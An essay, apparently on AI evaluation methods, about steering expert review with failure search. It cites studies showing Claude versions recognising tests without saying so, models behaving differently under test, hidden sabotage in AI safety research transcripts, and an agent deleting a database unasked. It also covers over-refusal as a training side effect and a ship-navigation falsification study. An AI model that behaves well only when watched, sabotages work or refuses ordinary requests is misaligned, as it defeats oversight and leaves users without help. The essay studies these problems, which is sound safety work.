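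A model's written reasoning may not show every case in which it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports measurements by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, the newer version identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older one. But the newer version mentioned them unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for the older one. Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The same paper cites an experiment in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models.

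Models may behave differently when they detect a test, and a search could make this problem better or worse. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a search that rewards failures will favour prompts that look real, and the expert will see realistic failures. But a model may also behave badly because it has inferred that the situation is simulated and its actions have no consequences. The search would then favour obviously artificial prompts and fill the expert's queue with failures that might not happen in real use.

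Replaying real conversations avoids most of these signs of a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts, it classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replays and 99% to 100% of standard tests. Replay works less well for the gravest risks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of these risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform, so a model could reasonably suspect a test. The institute argues that such a test can still be fair if the same tasks would make the model equally suspicious in real use.

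### Failures that an expert can recognise

A near mid-air collision is defined by two distances, so anyone can check whether one occurred. Some language-model failures are almost as clear, such as a wrong answer to an exam question or an agent deleting a database without permission. A program can check for these failures in place of the judge, so the search cannot exploit the judge's errors.

Many of the failures that matter most have no such test. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers judged whether the model had complied with a harmful request, and a reply could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work. This takes little expertise, and when the researchers checked 90 assignments themselves, they found 95% agreement. Judging whether instructions would work is harder, and the study provides no evidence on how well experts do it.

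Experts may miss a hidden failure even when they have enough time. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors spent 90 minutes on each project, with AI assistance and unlimited computation, and still struggled to find sabotage.

Search may help experts notice failures as well as save them time. People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, as weapons are in luggage scans. *Counting the Bandages* notes that its own experiment, which used a model as the reviewer, could not measure this *low-prevalence effect*. An expert who finds a failure in every second reply is probably more attentive than one who finds a failure in every hundredth.

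### Savings that nobody has measured

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many expert hours a failure search saves. The closest is *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), which uses a small model to choose the exam questions for which experts should label a larger model's answers. On one benchmark, 144 chosen labels estimated accuracy as precisely as 200 random ones, a saving of 28%. The saving in hours may be smaller, because difficult questions may take longer to label. The method also estimates average accuracy, whereas a safety expert is looking for rare failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for hidden failures by choosing which prompts to sample more often, but it saves computation rather than expert time.

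The case for using search is that it would still save expert time if the judge were much less accurate. In the example, an expert who reads flagged ordinary replies finds one failure in 112, so search wastes more of the expert's time only if fewer than 1 in 112 of its flags are real. A confirmed failure is useful whatever the judge's error rate. To estimate how often it happens, the expert can use weights from the methods for estimating rare outputs.

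The argument against directing expert review this way is that it can miss failures. The judge may not recognise them, the model may not produce them in a test, or the expert may read them and see nothing wrong. If all three happen to the same kind of failure, the expert will find no sign of it, and more hours of the same work won't change that. For aircraft, Lee and colleagues could check their search against random simulations of millions of encounters, using an unambiguous definition of failure. For language models, the corresponding check is the random sample that experts read, which is too small to detect a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

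On this evidence, search is a good way to choose which replies an expert should read, but its results are a poor reason to end the expert's review. The case for using search this way is strongest when a developer tests its own model for failures that a program can check, and weakest when an outside auditor looks for hidden intentions in a closed model.

### Training on the failures

Once an expert has confirmed a failure, the developer can use it in training. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a simulated ship. A neural network steers the ship towards a goal on the open sea, where the ship meets one other vessel. The international rules for preventing collisions sometimes require the ship to give way by clearly changing course. The researchers wrote this requirement in signal temporal logic.

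In each round of training, an optimiser searches for movements of the other vessel that make the ship break the rules, using up to 320 simulations for each new scenario. The other vessel must also obey the rules, so it can't cause a violation by sailing recklessly. The program adds 16 scenarios per round to a pool of 1,024, drops the oldest, and trains the ship on scenarios drawn from the pool.

The rules have the form "if the vessels meet in a certain way, the ship must give way", so a ship that never meets another vessel never breaks them. To avoid such runs, the researchers have the optimiser first produce an encounter and then search for a violation. They also convert distances, angles and speeds to a common time-based scale, which reduces the scale problem described earlier.

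They trained ships with three optimisers and compared these ships with one trained on random scenarios. Each result in the table is an average over ten training runs.

| | Trained on random scenarios | Trained on falsifying scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests: reached the goal | 75.1% | 44–47% |
| Random tests: had to give way | 21.0% | 33–38% |
| Random tests: kept the rules when it had to give way | 78.3% | 89–90% |
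| Random tests: kept the rules, all runs | 95.7% | 96–97% |
| Falsifying tests: kept the rules when it had to give way | 35.9% | 72–73% |
| Falsifying tests: kept the rules, all runs | 57.6% | 87% |

Training on falsifying scenarios made the ship much better at giving way, but it reached its goal far less often. In random tests, the share of all runs with a violation fell only from 4.3% to about 3.5%, because the ship got into more encounters. The large gains on falsifying tests also call for some caution, because those tests came from the pools used in training and the ships may have practised on some of them. However, the researchers tuned the training settings for the ship trained on random scenarios, which favoured that ship in the comparison.

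A developer who trains a language model on its failures faces the same trade-off. A model that refuses every request breaks no safety rules, so the developer also has to test whether the model still answers ordinary questions. A model trained only on its failures could easily lose some of that ability, as the ship lost much of its ability to reach the goal.

The ship's rules are formulas, so every scenario that breaks them is a real violation of the written requirement, but a judge can flag a good reply by mistake. If only 25% of the flags are correct, three out of four training examples would teach the model to avoid good replies, which is a strong reason to have experts check the flags before training on them. The developer should also keep some confirmed failures out of training, to test whether the repair works on cases the model wasn't trained on.

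Müller and colleagues repeated the search throughout training, so new scenarios targeted the ship's current weaknesses. Doing the same for a language model would require experts to check the new failures in every round.
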